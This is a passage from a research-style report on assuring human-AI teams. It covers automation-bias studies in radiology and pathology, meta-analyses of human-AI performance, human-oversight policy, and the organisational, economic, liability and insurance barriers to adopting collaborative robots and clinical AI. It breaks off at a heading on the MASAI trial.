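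External checks still help when the answer is easier to check than to produce. If an agent proposes which electricity lines to switch off for maintenance, a conventional program can calculate whether the remaining lines would overload, and reject the plan if they would. The engineers then need much less evidence about how the agent chose the lines. No such program can confirm that an agent's summary of a patient's notes includes everything important, so a doctor has to read the notes.

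## What makes the human part hard to assure?

If a doctor has to check an AI's summary of a patient's notes, the assurance case needs a figure for how often the doctor notices a mistake. That figure can't be inferred from the doctor's qualifications alone, because it also depends on how busy the doctor is, how the screen presents the summary and how often the AI has been right before.

### How often do experts catch a wrong suggestion?

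*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, says the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias in medicine comes from a study of mammograms (breast X-rays). In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each one a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. Each image came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

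| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The group sizes come from *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America. The very experienced radiologists had worked for more than 15 years on average.

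The three groups did almost equally well when the suggestions were right, so a test with only correct suggestions would have shown little reason to prefer experienced readers. The last column gives the catch rate used in the joint failure formula. If readers like these used software with a 5% error rate, joint failures would affect about 4.0% of images read by inexperienced readers and 2.7% of those read by very experienced ones.

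These rates may not hold in a hospital, because the AI was simulated and was wrong on 30% of the images in the main set. The experiment also compared wrong advice only with right advice, so it doesn't show how the radiologists would have rated the same 12 images without advice.

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers searched 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery that can burst), with and without AI. On scans where the AI reported an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and in only 7 of 30 with it. For moderately experienced readers, the number fell from 18 to 14. For very experienced readers, it was 19 both times.

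Experience helps, but it's unclear how much. Very experienced readers rejected all of the AI's false aneurysm findings in one study but failed to catch more than half of the wrong AI suggestions on mammograms in the other. Both studies had only a handful of such readers, so the difference could be due to the task or to chance.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of time pressure in *Stuck on Suggestions*. They had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI's estimates. Time was limited for half of the images. Time pressure didn't make the experts abandon correct judgements more often, but when they did, they ended up further from the truth. An earlier report of the experiment, *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*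 (2024), gives their average reliance on the AI in these cases as 0.58 without time pressure and 0.65 with it, where 0 means ignoring the AI's figure and 1 means adopting it.

In the same experiment, whether the AI helped depends on how the researchers measured accuracy. With the AI, the experts' estimates were closer to the truth on average. But when the researchers looked only at whether each estimate was above or below 25%, the AI's advice had corrected 29 wrong judgements and overturned 38 correct ones. Both results can be true because an estimate that moves from 60% to 45% when the truth is 40% improves a lot but stays above 25%, while one that moves from 24% to 26% when the truth is 23% gets only slightly worse but ends up on the wrong side of 25%.

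Rosbach and colleagues report an automation bias rate of 7%, or 38 of 560 aided estimates. This rate can't be compared with the mammography result or taken as a sign of milder bias, because the 560 estimates include the many cases in which the AI was right, while the mammography figures cover only cases in which it was wrong.

Doctors who read an image correctly may still follow a wrong AI estimate when they decide how to manage the patient. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with trainee doctors, some trainees put a breast image in the right category although the AI's risk estimate pointed to a different one. In 19.4% of these cases, they still changed the patient's management to follow the AI. A test that recorded only the category they chose would have counted those cases as successes.

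### Is the pair better than either one alone?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare results across different tasks, the paper used Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of the scores.

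Combinations of people and AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). If scores follow a bell curve, the second figure puts the average combination at about the 41st percentile of the better one's results. If people weighed the AI's evidence perfectly, this loss would not occur, so they must often weigh it badly.

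The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When people were better alone, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better alone, adding a person lowered performance (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same design for different tasks:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
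| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Their explanation is that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI, while people who are bad at the task can't. This is a problem for human oversight because a hospital has most reason to buy software that outperforms its staff, and those staff may be the least able to tell when it is wrong.

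The pattern has continued with generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covered 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People working with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two working alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 results, because few of the experiments tested the AI alone. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

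Both analyses show that adding a competent person to a good AI can make the result worse. They do not show that hospitals should remove the radiologist. The tasks ranged from medical images to house prices, and results varied widely between experiments. An average score also treats all errors alike, but a person who makes many small mistakes may be well worth having if they prevent one fatal one.

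### When people change but the software doesn't

Most of these experiments are short, while a radiologist may use the same software for years. Sujan's *Considering human-machine interaction*, guidance from York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy, warns that people need opportunities to practise and keep their skills when AI takes over part of a job. AI can also increase their workload.

In the earlier scan example, the radiologist caught 40% of the tumours the software missed, leaving 30,000 that both missed. If the catch rate falls to 30% after two years because the radiologist reads fewer scans carefully, that number rises to 35,000, even though nobody has changed the software. The evidence is then out of date, much as it would be if the manufacturer had retrained the model, except that there is no new version number to record the change.

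Little is known about how quickly this happens. Vaccaro and colleagues say their 2026 estimates don't establish how working with AI affects learning or skill retention.

### How little evidence comes from critical work

*Unpacking Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Industries* (Bach, Kristiansen and colleagues, 2023) is a review of studies that tested a specific AI system with its real users in a safety-critical industry. The first version kept 13 of 481 articles, according to a summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. The revised version kept 24 of 640.

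The low percentage is weak evidence of the research gap that Bach and colleagues see in it, because they deliberately used broad search terms, which bring in many irrelevant articles. The 24 studies themselves are more worrying. Seventeen were about healthcare. The reviewers estimated that 16 of the systems had got no further than the laboratory or a proof of concept, and that none had been proven in real operation. The average study had about 27 users.

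The studies also mostly measured subjective things, such as how much users trusted the AI. In an assurance case, a trust score can't replace the rate at which users catch the AI's errors, because someone may trust a system completely and still check every output, or distrust it and accept its suggestions because they have a long queue of work.

Projects that specialise in assurance have neglected the workplace too. *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments* (Preston, Sujan and Habli, 2025) examined 22 demonstrator projects from a York programme on assuring autonomous systems. The projects' settings included hospitals, cars, ships, factories and mines. Only one project, ASSIST, had used a method for understanding the wider system of work around the AI.

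ASSIST took an AI platform that had been piloted in Copenhagen and adapted it for the Welsh Ambulance Service. Its researchers observed and interviewed people, then described the work in terms of six elements: people, tasks, tools, organisation, physical surroundings and external environment. This method can reveal problems that no accuracy test would. For example, call handlers might turn off an alert because it always appears while they are typing an address.

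The count of one may be slightly unfair to the projects. In their table, Preston and colleagues describe another project, on managing medication, as focused on the clinical system rather than the technology. A satellite that looks for wildfires also needs less study of its users than an ambulance control room does. But the projects included robots for homes and factories, where the way people work can easily determine whether a robot is safe.

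### Where two decision loops meet

Engineers can look for these problems before they build anything. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, treat the person and the machine as two decision loops. Each one observes the situation, makes sense of it, decides and acts, possibly at very different speeds. Their method has five steps:

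1. Draw both loops in one diagram of the activity.
2. Mark each point where information passes between the person and the machine.
3. Apply a general list of possible failures to each point.
4. Rewrite those failures in terms of the particular job.
5. Trace each failure back to its causes and forward to its effects.

For step 3, they suggest two sets of questions. The first is about the machine's output, including how accurate it is, whether its errors follow a pattern, whether a small change in the input alters it a lot, and how the machine behaves near the limits of the conditions it was designed for. The second set is about whether the person uses the output as the designer intended, misuses it, abuses it or ignores it.

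Their example is an imaginary AI that recommends a landing order to an air traffic controller. It was inspired by an incident in December 2023, in which a busy controller missed an earlier chance to land an aircraft with a fuel emergency. Suppose (the figures are invented) that the AI updates its recommendation every 5 seconds and the controller needs 12 seconds to check one. Two aircraft are almost equally well placed to land next, so small changes in their measured speeds keep reversing the recommended order.

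The AI and the controller may each do well in separate tests but still work badly together. Every order the AI recommends may be safe, and the controller may be excellent at checking them, but the recommendation can change twice before the controller has finished. The controller may then start to ignore the AI and lose its help at the busiest time of day, or may accept whatever is on the screen, which would let any bad recommendation through.

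The failure traces back to the AI's instability. The engineers could make the AI keep each recommendation for at least 20 seconds unless a new one would save a lot of time. That creates another hazard, because an aircraft could declare an emergency just after the 20 seconds begin, so emergencies need to override the delay. The engineers then have to go through the diagram again with the new rule included.

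The method requires few resources and is useful for deciding what to test. It doesn't estimate how often a controller would stop checking, and Larwood and colleagues leave the tracing step largely to the analyst's judgement. They also haven't shown that it finds hazards that established methods miss.

### Can evidence about one team support claims about another?

A manufacturer may want to cite a published experiment instead of running its own. Hughes and Habli's five types of human-AI team cast doubt on this approach, but their work also provides a way to check whether two teams are alike. They describe a team by how its members depend on each other, whether they could swap roles, who leads, how they communicate, where they are and how long the team lasts.

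A radiologist who reads a scan after software has marked it depends on the software in sequence, while a pilot and an AI flying together depend on each other continuously. Teams may also differ greatly in how long they last, from an hour for an experiment to decades for a hospital department. An assessor who sees several such differences has good reason to ask for a new test. But the scheme doesn't show which differences matter most, so a close match only modestly supports reusing the evidence.

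Ahmed, Anni and Rony (2026), in *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration*, look at how problems develop over time. They divide a collaboration into allocating tasks, interacting, giving feedback and long-term adoption, and they identify six groups of risks:

- too much or too little trust
- mental overload
- unclear accountability
- loss of skill
- conflicting goals
- anxiety and stress about the technology

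In the model proposed by Ahmed and colleagues, one risk often leads to another. If managers give a person nothing to do but click "approve", that person may stop following the situation and later be unable to step in. A remedy can also do harm. Detailed explanations are supposed to help a doctor judge the AI's advice, but a tired doctor may find them too long to read and accept the advice anyway. Ahmed and colleagues based the model on existing literature and haven't tested it, so it's better used as a checklist than as a prediction.

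### Can oversight rules make flawed systems acceptable?

Lawmakers often respond to doubts about an AI by requiring a person to oversee it. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that this can make matters worse. Green examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world and concluded that they assume people can provide oversight that most research suggests they can't provide reliably.

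If the law allows an algorithm as long as a person makes the final decision, an agency can adopt a bad algorithm and point to the person as the safeguard. Green calls the result "a false sense of security". Suppose a welfare office buys software that wrongly flags many honest claims as fraud, and a caseworker with 80 files a day approves most of the flags. The caseworker's review makes the software lawful to use without making it any better, and the office can blame the caseworker when the errors come to light.

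Defenders of oversight can answer that poor results come from oversight that is poorly set up. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis. In the typical study, participants completed a single session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on whether they had been right. Only 10 studies included such feedback.

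When participants saw the AI's explanations but got no feedback, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, they tended to do better (*g* = 0.30), but that estimate comes from only 24 results and its interval includes zero. No study directly compared feedback with no feedback, so the difference may have another cause. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2026 analysis also found better results when people and AI did separate parts of a task, which suggests that asking a person to recheck everything may be a poor design.

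Feedback is harder to provide in a hospital than in a laboratory. A radiologist may learn about a missed tumour a year later or never, and Berger and colleagues note that delayed or noisy feedback hinders learning. Hospitals could train radiologists on old scans with known outcomes, but the radiologists would need time set aside for it.

Green would allow an agency to rely on human oversight if the agency publishes evidence that it works and wins public approval. Without that evidence, Green argues, the agency shouldn't use the algorithm. The disagreement is therefore about what to do until that evidence exists, and Green has the better case. The experiments show catch rates from about 20% to 45% in a single task, so a rule that requires only a person's presence guarantees very little. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires more than presence, but it doesn't require a particular catch rate.

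Green's conclusion that people can't oversee algorithms reliably is less secure outside government. Many of Green's examples are decisions about bail or child welfare, where the right decision may never become clear. A biopsy can show whether a radiologist was right to overrule the software, which makes oversight in medicine easier to measure and improve.

### What would a test of oversight record?

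A useful test would put typical users in front of the real screen, with their normal workload and a set of cases whose correct answers are known. Some of the AI's outputs would be wrong. For each case, the testers would record:

- the person's judgement without the AI, from a separate session some weeks earlier
- the AI's output and whether it was right
- the person's judgement with the AI, and how long it took
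- what the person then did, such as ordering a biopsy
- the person's experience and the number of cases waiting

From these records, the testers can calculate how often people catch the AI's errors, with separate figures for things it missed and false alarms. They can also see how often people reject correct output and how often the AI talks them out of a correct judgement. If the judgement is a number, they can use the weight of advice, which Rosbach and colleagues describe:

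weight of advice = (final judgement − initial judgement) / (AI's advice − initial judgement)

Someone who first estimates 20%, sees the AI's estimate of 40% and settles on 30% has given the AI's estimate a weight of 0.5. A high weight is good when the AI is right and bad when it's wrong, so testers should report these cases separately. They should also repeat the test after several months of use to see whether people have become less careful or lost skill.

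The hardest choice is how often the AI should be wrong in the test. Suppose people catch 40% of the AI's errors, and the testers want to estimate that rate to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. They need about 370 AI errors (1.96² × 0.4 × 0.6 / 0.05²). If the AI errs in 5% of cases, as it does in normal use, they need about 7,400 readings, and more if the same few people do all of them. If the testers raise the error rate to 30%, they need only about 1,230. But users in Bach and colleagues' review said they immediately trusted an AI less when they saw it make mistakes. People who see errors that often may become much more alert than they would be at work, and the test would then overestimate the share of errors they catch.

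Screening trials avoid this by measuring the pair on real patients, but they take far more time and people. Users' records can also reveal problems after a system enters service, and Larwood and colleagues suggest monitoring operators for unusual patterns of acceptance. If the software is wrong in 5% of cases and a radiologist has accepted all of its last 2,000 outputs, the radiologist has probably accepted about 100 errors.

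## Which barriers are organisational or economic?

A hospital could test its radiologists and software together, get an excellent result and still not use the software, because it would also have to pay for it, connect it to old computers and find time to train people. Safety evidence does not solve these problems, and producing it also costs money.

### Many robots, little close collaboration

*Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, a September 2026 press release from the International Federation of Robotics, reports that factories had a record 5 million industrial robots in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier, and installed more than 600,000 that year. These figures include arms that run a fixed program inside a cage, so they are a poor measure of how widely collaborative AI is used. The release gives no separate figure for collaborative robots, which the federation defines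 as robots with limited power and force that are designed to work alongside people.

Other counts of collaborative robots cover only part of the market. RoboticsTomorrow's *Robot Orders Grow 6.6% in 2025* (2026) reports that they made up nearly 20% of the robots companies ordered in 2025, and 28.6% in the last quarter. But the count for that quarter covers 10,325 robots, about 7% of the number factories worldwide install in an average quarter. EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety and health agency, cites a 2024 survey in which 10% of respondents in industry reported collaborative robots at their workplace.

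Sales of robots in general seem to follow investment more than safety evidence. In 2025 installations rose 20% in China, while *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'* (Popa, 2026) reported an 11% fall in the EU. Installations in Brazil rose 38% because car makers bought about three times as many robots as the year before, probably as a result of Chinese investment. The main robot safety standard is international, so it can't easily explain why sales rose in Brazil and fell in Italy.

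Companies that buy collaborative robots may not use them collaboratively. *Collaborative or Simply Uncaged* (2020) reports interviews with nine manufacturing experts, who said that most applications involved only low-level interaction, such as pressing start and stop buttons. Companies rarely moved the robots between jobs, although flexibility was supposed to be one of their attractions. The experts thought that closer collaboration still required traditional robotics skills.

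Nine interviews can't show how common this is, but a survey by Irish Manufacturing Research (IMR) had a similar result. *The Human-Robot Collaboration Promise* (Post, 2025) reports that 73% of participants had started or deployed a collaborative application, but that most of the collaboration was sequential, meaning that the person and the robot took turns. Post's summary appears on the website of a company that sells safety equipment. The 73% is also far above the 10% in the European survey, probably because IMR's participants were companies with a particular interest in robots. The finding about taking turns is easier to believe, because EU-OSHA attributes a similar judgement to the International Federation of Robotics.

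This may be because companies want closer collaboration but cannot show that it is safe, or because they have little use for it. *Challenges in the Safety-Security Co-Assurance of Collaborative Industrial Robots* (Gleirscher, Johnson and colleagues, 2020) supports the first explanation. It reports that many manufacturers found the guidance on collaborative robots inadequate and had too few examples of good practice, so they fell back on barriers and on keeping people and robots apart. The 2025 edition of the robot standard has since changed the guidance.

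Many companies are experimenting with robots despite safety concerns. In a survey of 165 people by Fraunhofer IPA (2025), a German research institute for manufacturing, safety was still a top concern. But 65% of participants from small and medium-sized firms said they were already running pilots with mobile manipulators, which are robot arms on a moving base, as did over 70% of those from large manufacturers.

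### When a safe robot is too slow

A robot cell built by IMR gives some support to the second explanation, that close collaboration often isn't worth having. IMR's engineers thought unclear safety requirements were holding back Irish manufacturers, so they wanted to show how to meet those requirements. EFFRA's *Human–Robot Collaboration* describes how a robot arm and an operator assembled a medical device in the same workspace, without external sensors or other safety equipment. For safety, the engineers relied on task design and limits on the arm's force, power and speed.

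The human-robot cell passed a risk assessment by an outside body, but it took too long over each product to be viable. EFFRA's *Human-Robot Collaboration 2.0* describes how, in the second phase, engineers removed unnecessary movements and waiting, improved the robot arm's path, and added safety devices that slowed or stopped the arm when the person was close. With some cheap devices, the cell produced more than a person working alone, and the investment could pay for itself in as little as two years.

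This was a demonstration, and two years is the best case. Still, a factory would have had no good reason to buy the first version, even though it had the supposedly missing evidence. The extra devices helped because they let the arm move faster when nobody was near. *The State of Industrial Robotics* (2020) reports a more general debate about whether shared workspaces are worthwhile, given the limits on speed and force.

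The size of the protective field, the zone in which a person's presence stops the robot, also affects output. A large field lets the arm move fast but catches more people who are only walking past. A small field causes fewer stops, but the arm may have to move more slowly so that it can stop in time. Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, choose the field with the smallest expected loss:

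loss = (cost of a stop × stop rate) + cost of lower speed × (1 − permitted speed / normal speed)

Suppose each stop costs 20 seconds and a 10% cut in speed costs 10% of output. With invented figures, the choice might look like this:

| Protective field | Stops per hour | Permitted speed | Output lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 12 | 100% | 6.7% |
| Medium | 5 | 97% | 5.8% |
| Small | 3 | 90% | 11.7% |

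An engineer who knows only the robot's stopping distance can't work out how often people will trigger a stop. Bajrami and colleagues therefore put a camera in two working robot cells, recorded where people went over several shifts and calculated how many stops each possible protective field would have caused. In one cell, the safety distance could shrink from 1.744 to 1.435 metres and still meet the separation requirement. Productivity across the two cells rose by an average of 9%.

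### A risk assessment for every installation

A robot's danger depends on the whole installation, so its manufacturer can't do the risk assessment in advance. For robots that may touch people, EU-OSHA writes that a risk assessment has to determine and verify the force and pressure limits for the specific workplace. The assessment should also cover the pace of work, training and whether people will work alone. Copying the settings from another robot cell may not work, since Bajrami and colleagues found noticeably different foot traffic around cells of similar size and equipment.

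Much of the cost is the time of skilled staff. Bajrami and colleagues cite a survey of German integrators in which 43.8% of all reported implementation problems related directly to the risk assessment. The integrators saw it as time-consuming and largely subjective.

Suppose a small firm pays €60,000 for a robot cell that saves €30,000 a year, and the risk assessment takes 80 hours at €100 an hour. The €8,000 assessment lengthens the payback period from 2 years to about 2.3, which probably won't stop the purchase. But if the firm makes short runs of different products and has to spend €4,000 on a new assessment four times a year, its annual saving falls to €14,000 and the payback period rises to almost five years. Assessment is less of a barrier for a large plant with 20 identical cells, which can reuse much of the first assessment and may have its own safety engineers.

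Repeated assessment is a particular problem for flexible robots, even at large companies. In the Danish Technological Institute's *Complex safety certification hinders collaboration between humans and robots*, Lars Hyldal, an automation specialist at the drug company Novo Nordisk, describes a robot that does one task today and another tomorrow. He wanted a single CE marking, the manufacturer's declaration that a product meets EU requirements, to cover current and future applications.

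Five research and technology organisations ran COVR, an EU-funded project. Its online test instructions can save a small firm some of the time it would spend working out what to measure, but somebody still has to take the measurements in the factory. Following the instructions also doesn't give Hyldal a certificate for unforeseen jobs.

Once a cell has passed acceptance testing, its owner has a reason not to change it. Bajrami and colleagues found no test customers beyond the two companies in their study, and even those two were reluctant to modify a safety concept that had already passed, because any change requires a new risk assessment. Worries about data protection also made companies harder to persuade. Among the German integrators, 66% thought safety data would help them during a risk assessment, but only 32% thought it worthwhile to reassess a cell that was already running.

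Two companies are a small sample, and others may have turned the product down for ordinary reasons. But if this reluctance is common, strict assurance can keep a worse design in use. Bajrami and colleagues suggest using their method before a cell opens, when the factory has to do an assessment anyway, though the engineers would then have to predict the foot traffic instead of measuring it.

### Approved software that hospitals don't use

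Hospitals can have trouble both before and after they choose an AI product. In 2023 NHS England, which oversees the English health service, began a £21 million programme to bring AI for chest diagnosis to 66 hospital trusts, the organisations that run NHS hospitals. The software puts urgent scans first and marks possible abnormalities for staff.

A University College London team led by Angus Ramsay evaluated the programme in 2025 and found that agreeing contracts took 4 to 10 months longer than planned. In June 2025, 18 months after the contracts should have been complete, 23 of the 66 trusts (35%) were not yet using the software on patients, though some of these may have started since. Clinical staff had little time for the project, the software had to work with old and varied computer systems, and some staff didn't understand AI or were sceptical of it.

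The programme had funding and was buying products that were already legal to sell, so neither a lack of money nor a missing approval explains the delay well. Better safety evidence, especially from large trials like those in breast screening, might have persuaded some sceptics. But it wouldn't have connected the software to hospitals' image archives or given radiologists time for training. Dedicated project managers and shared expertise between hospitals did help, according to the researchers.

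Following Adelard's advice for nuclear sites and running the test of oversight described earlier would both add to this workload. A test with 7,400 readings takes a lot of radiologists' time, which is scarcest at the hospitals that most need help with their scans.

### Do staff want to use it?

Staff may like an AI system even when nobody knows whether it helps the people they serve. *Benefits and Barriers to Human-AI Teaming for Crisis Counseling* (Pham, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026) studies an Indian helpline where counsellors exchange written messages with people in distress. Since March 2025, counsellors have been able to ask an AI for a draft reply, which they can send, edit or discard. The helpline gave the system to more than 200 counsellors, and it has supported over a million of their messages.

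Of 56 counsellors who answered a survey, 98.2% found the system helpful and 78.6% said it reduced their stress. The survey went only to people who had used the system for at least a month, so it left out those who tried it and stopped, or never started. Counsellors had several reasons for using it less:

- Drafts could be repetitive or overlook the context.
- In the interviews, 18 of 20 counsellors worried about authenticity, and one pointed out that the sentences were "still not my sentences".
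- More than half of those interviewed worried about losing their skills.
- Some clients asked whether they were talking to an AI, and counsellors described using the system less after that happened.

The last problem isn't entirely due to the AI. Clients at the same helpline also suspected AI in 1.5% of conversations where counsellors had no AI help.

Counsellors disagreed about whether the system helped in the most dangerous cases. 19.6% said it helped most with suicidal or self-harming clients, while 14.3% said it helped least with them. One new counsellor preferred to write their own reply in a high-risk conversation rather than wait for a draft. More experienced counsellors were much more likely to think the system helped keep clients safe.

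Pham and colleagues didn't measure what happened to the clients. They mention earlier work at the helpline in which counselling quality improved with AI, but better messages don't necessarily lead to better outcomes. A trial that followed the clients might reassure counsellors who doubt the drafts. It would do much less to reassure a counsellor who feels that someone in crisis deserves a reply from a person, because that objection would apply even if the AI's messages were excellent.

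Staff don't always resist new technology. Sanneman, Fourie and Shah (2020) interviewed robot makers, manufacturers and research institutes in Europe and concluded that workers' resistance had played little part in slowing adoption. They attributed this to European laws that limit layoffs and to leading companies involving workers in redesigning production lines. Managers can involve workers in this way without any new safety evidence.

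### Who would do the assuring?

A small firm without safety specialists can pay a competent outsider to assess an AI system, if it can find one. In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology counted 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market, with about 12,500 employees. They added about £1 billion to the economy in 2024. Independent assessors made up a relatively small part of this market, which also includes companies that assure their own systems.

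The department named four problems:

- **Quality.** Buyers can't easily tell good assessors from bad ones. None of the existing certificates of competence in AI assurance came from an organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation body, and technical standards were still developing.
- **Skills.** An assessor may need to know machine learning, law, governance and the industry in question. Assurance companies struggled to find such people and mostly trained their own.
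- **Access to information.** Developers may not want to show an assessor their training data or model, because these are trade secrets or because sharing them creates a security risk.
- **Innovation.** Assessors need new methods as AI changes, but there were few places where they could develop them with the companies that build the models.

The department's first remedy was to build a profession, with a skills framework and possibly registration later. It thought certifying assessors' methods was premature, since a certificate could imply agreement about good practice that doesn't exist yet. Certification can also be slow and expensive. In a survey the department cited on security certification for computer products, approval took an average of six months to a year, and many firms opted out because of the cost.

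Progress since then has been mostly institutional. *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure* (Buckley, 2026), a paper for the trade association techUK, reports that a consortium is working on the AI assurance profession and that the National Physical Laboratory has opened a centre for AI measurement. Most organisations in the essential services it covers, such as energy, water and transport, buy AI from someone else, and Buckley thinks they need to establish who is responsible for its risks at every stage.

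The purchase of an AI system can easily stop because nobody in the organisation has the authority to accept its remaining risk. Suppose a water company wants software that advises operators when to open a valve. The IT department can judge the software's security, the engineers understand the valve, and the lawyers read the contract. If nobody can accept the risk that remains, the software may stay in a pilot for years, however good the evidence is. It may also go into use because each department thinks another one has checked it.

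Buckley also wants assurance evidence that several buyers can reuse. As a hypothetical example, if 20 water companies each pay £50,000 for a full assessment of the same product, they spend £1 million in total. If they share one £50,000 assessment and each spend £15,000 on local checks, they spend £350,000. The saving depends on correctly separating the evidence that companies can share from the evidence each must gather itself. Tests of the software's calculations could carry over between companies, but the rate at which operators catch its errors may not, because their screens, training and workload differ.

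techUK represents technology companies, some of which would profit if more organisations bought AI or assurance. It also leads the industry advisory group of the government's consortium. It therefore has an interest in describing assurance as the way to increase adoption, as it does throughout the paper. Its criticism of the supply side is more persuasive, because it is less flattering to the industry. In techUK's *DSIT's AI assurance roadmap takes its next step*, the association wrote that organisations want assurance but that the profession to deliver it credibly doesn't exist yet.

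Buckley recommends that the government map where these industries use AI and who is responsible for it. If no such map exists yet, nobody can say with much confidence how widely these services use AI, let alone how much assurance has contributed to that use.

### Liability and insurance

A buyer also needs to know who will pay if the person and the AI fail together. Suppose scan-reading software misses a tumour, the radiologist misses it too, and the patient sues. The hospital may blame the software, while the seller may reply that its instructions required the radiologist to check every scan. If neither knows how a court would divide the damages, each may refuse a contract that leaves it with the risk. Robot makers have a similar problem, and *IFR names top 5 global robotics trends of 2026* (Hernández Dalas, 2026) reports that legal ambiguity about liability has led to calls for clearer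 rules.

The EU has partly settled who is liable for defective software. Its revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. A patient injured by defective software will be able to claim against its maker without proving negligence. The maker and the hospital may still argue about how to share the cost.

Insurance replaces an unpredictable loss with a regular premium, but to set the premium an insurer has to estimate how often the loss will happen. Suppose a dangerous contact with a robot arm would cost €200,000, and the arm runs for 2,000 hours a year. If the evidence shows only that such contacts happen less than once in 50,000 hours, a cautious insurer has to allow for up to €8,000 a year in claims. If the evidence supports a limit of one in a million hours, that falls to €400. The arm may be equally safe in both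 cases, but the better evidence saves up to €7,600 a year, enough to pay for a fair amount of testing.

Liability can also make companies less willing to look for problems. If a team records a weakness and doesn't correct it, a future claimant can use the record as evidence. A company that never looked has no such record, although a court may hold its failure to look against it. Buckley recommends including AI in existing systems for reporting incidents, but companies will report more honestly if they know how others can use the reports.

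### Which barriers would better assurance lower?

"Better assurance" can mean stronger evidence or cheaper evidence. A rule that requires every factory to do more tests raises the cost of each installation, while clear test instructions and shared assessments reduce it. The same reform can lower costs for some buyers and raise them for others. For example, a shared assessment can be cheaper than separate ones but still cost more than in the case where a careless buyer would have skipped assessment.

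| Barrier | Effect of stronger safety evidence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers can't check a seller's claims | Lowers | An independent assessor can check them |
| Lack of good examples for engineers to follow | Lowers, if companies publish the evidence | Others can copy a design and its tests |
| Staff doubt that the AI works | Probably lowers | Some doubts are about performance |
| Insurers can't estimate losses | Lowers | A tighter limit on failures allows a lower price |
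| Cost of assessing each installation | Raises | More tests take more skilled time |
| Reluctance to change an accepted system | Raises | Each change means repeating more work |
| Shortage of assessors | Raises at first | More companies compete for the same people |
| Developers' trade secrets | Raises | Assessors ask to see more of the system |
| The robot is too slow or saves too little | Leaves unchanged | Evidence doesn't increase output |
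| Old computer systems and overworked staff | Leaves unchanged, or worsens slightly | Testing also takes staff time |
| Nobody owns the risk, or liability is unclear | Mostly leaves unchanged | Managers, contracts and courts decide this |
| Staff or clients want a human reply | Leaves unchanged | The objection isn't about errors |

The costs in the middle of the table fall most heavily on small firms, which have fewer specialists and fewer robots to spread the costs over. Industrial Technology's *Cobot shipments will more than double by 2030* already lists slower adoption by small and medium-sized firms as one reason some regions have lost market share in collaborative robots. A demanding assurance rule could therefore increase use among hospitals and large manufacturers while reducing it among small workshops.

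## What happened where evidence came before wide use?

Driverless taxis and AI for breast screening both went through large studies or staged trials before they were widely used. If a lack of evidence was holding use back, we would expect buyers and regulators to have waited for the results and acted soon after. Some screening programmes did roughly that, but one of the earliest began using AI before any randomised trial had results, and England's programme has only just started its own trial.

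### How software and radiologists share the reading

In many European screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram independently, and a further discussion settles disagreements. This takes a lot of specialists' time, and very few of the images show cancer. AI software can take over part of the work in several ways:

- It scores the images first, and the score decides whether one radiologist or two will read them. This is triage.
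- It takes the place of the second radiologist.
- It acts as a third reader, which can send a case for discussion even if both radiologists thought it normal. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, that tried this.
- It works as a safety net, which shows an alert only after a radiologist has called a highly suspicious image normal.

The order matters because automation bias has less influence on a radiologist who has already made a judgement when the alert appears.

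### The MASAI trial

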